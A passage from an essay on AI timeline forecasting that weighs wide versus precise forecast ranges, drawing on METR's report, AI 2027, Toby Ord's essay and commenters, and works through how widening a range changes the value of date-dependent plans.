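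Others also revised their views after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though there were also many sceptics. Kokotajlo's range from early in the year already extended to as early as 2027, so a wide interval would have served a planner well here.

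The same episode also supports the case for precision. The group found out that its model was wrong because the model's prediction for November 2026 was precise. If the group had published only a range of 2027 to 2050 for the final milestone, METR's estimate would have fallen well within it, and there would have been no discrepancy to explain.

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a similar reason for writing *AI 2027*, complaining that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true but thinks working out a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable, even an unlikely one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date at all, but puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 6%. It also says that more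 precise predictions from Anthropic would have been better, including some about what would happen along the way.

*Value of Precision* (2017) found that replacing numerical probabilities with broad categories consistently made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and not only for events in the near future. But this finding is about rounding, which discards distinctions a forecaster has already made. An honest wide distribution can still give a precise chance of arrival in each year. The finding is a better argument against widening a range by habit and no longer noticing which evidence should have narrowed it.

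The complaint that wide ranges are useless for planning is partly fair in conversation. One commenter on Ord's essay had been telling friends that AI catastrophe could well come between 2030 and 2040, but this seemed "pathetically vague" to most people. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This wording attaches a rough probability to each date, which is more useful than a range with no stated probability.

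Another commenter agreed with Ord that the distribution should be wide but disagreed about what to do with it. They thought most people should still focus on short timelines, because work done now has more influence if AI arrives soon and usually remains useful if it doesn't. This commenter gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within 2.5 years and 50% within 5, which is almost exactly the example's range after multiplying by 1.5.

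*Enough about AI timelines* instead advises choosing actions that work on any timeline, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. That is sensible where such actions exist, but many plans depend on the date. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

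The same book has an even chance of coming too late for the forecaster with a median of 5 years, whether or not they widen the range. Widening matters more for plans with shorter or longer deadlines. A safeguard that takes a year to build has a 1% chance of being too late under the original range and 7% under the wider one. For a training programme that is useful only if AI takes more than 20 years, the chance of being useful rises from 3% to 10%.
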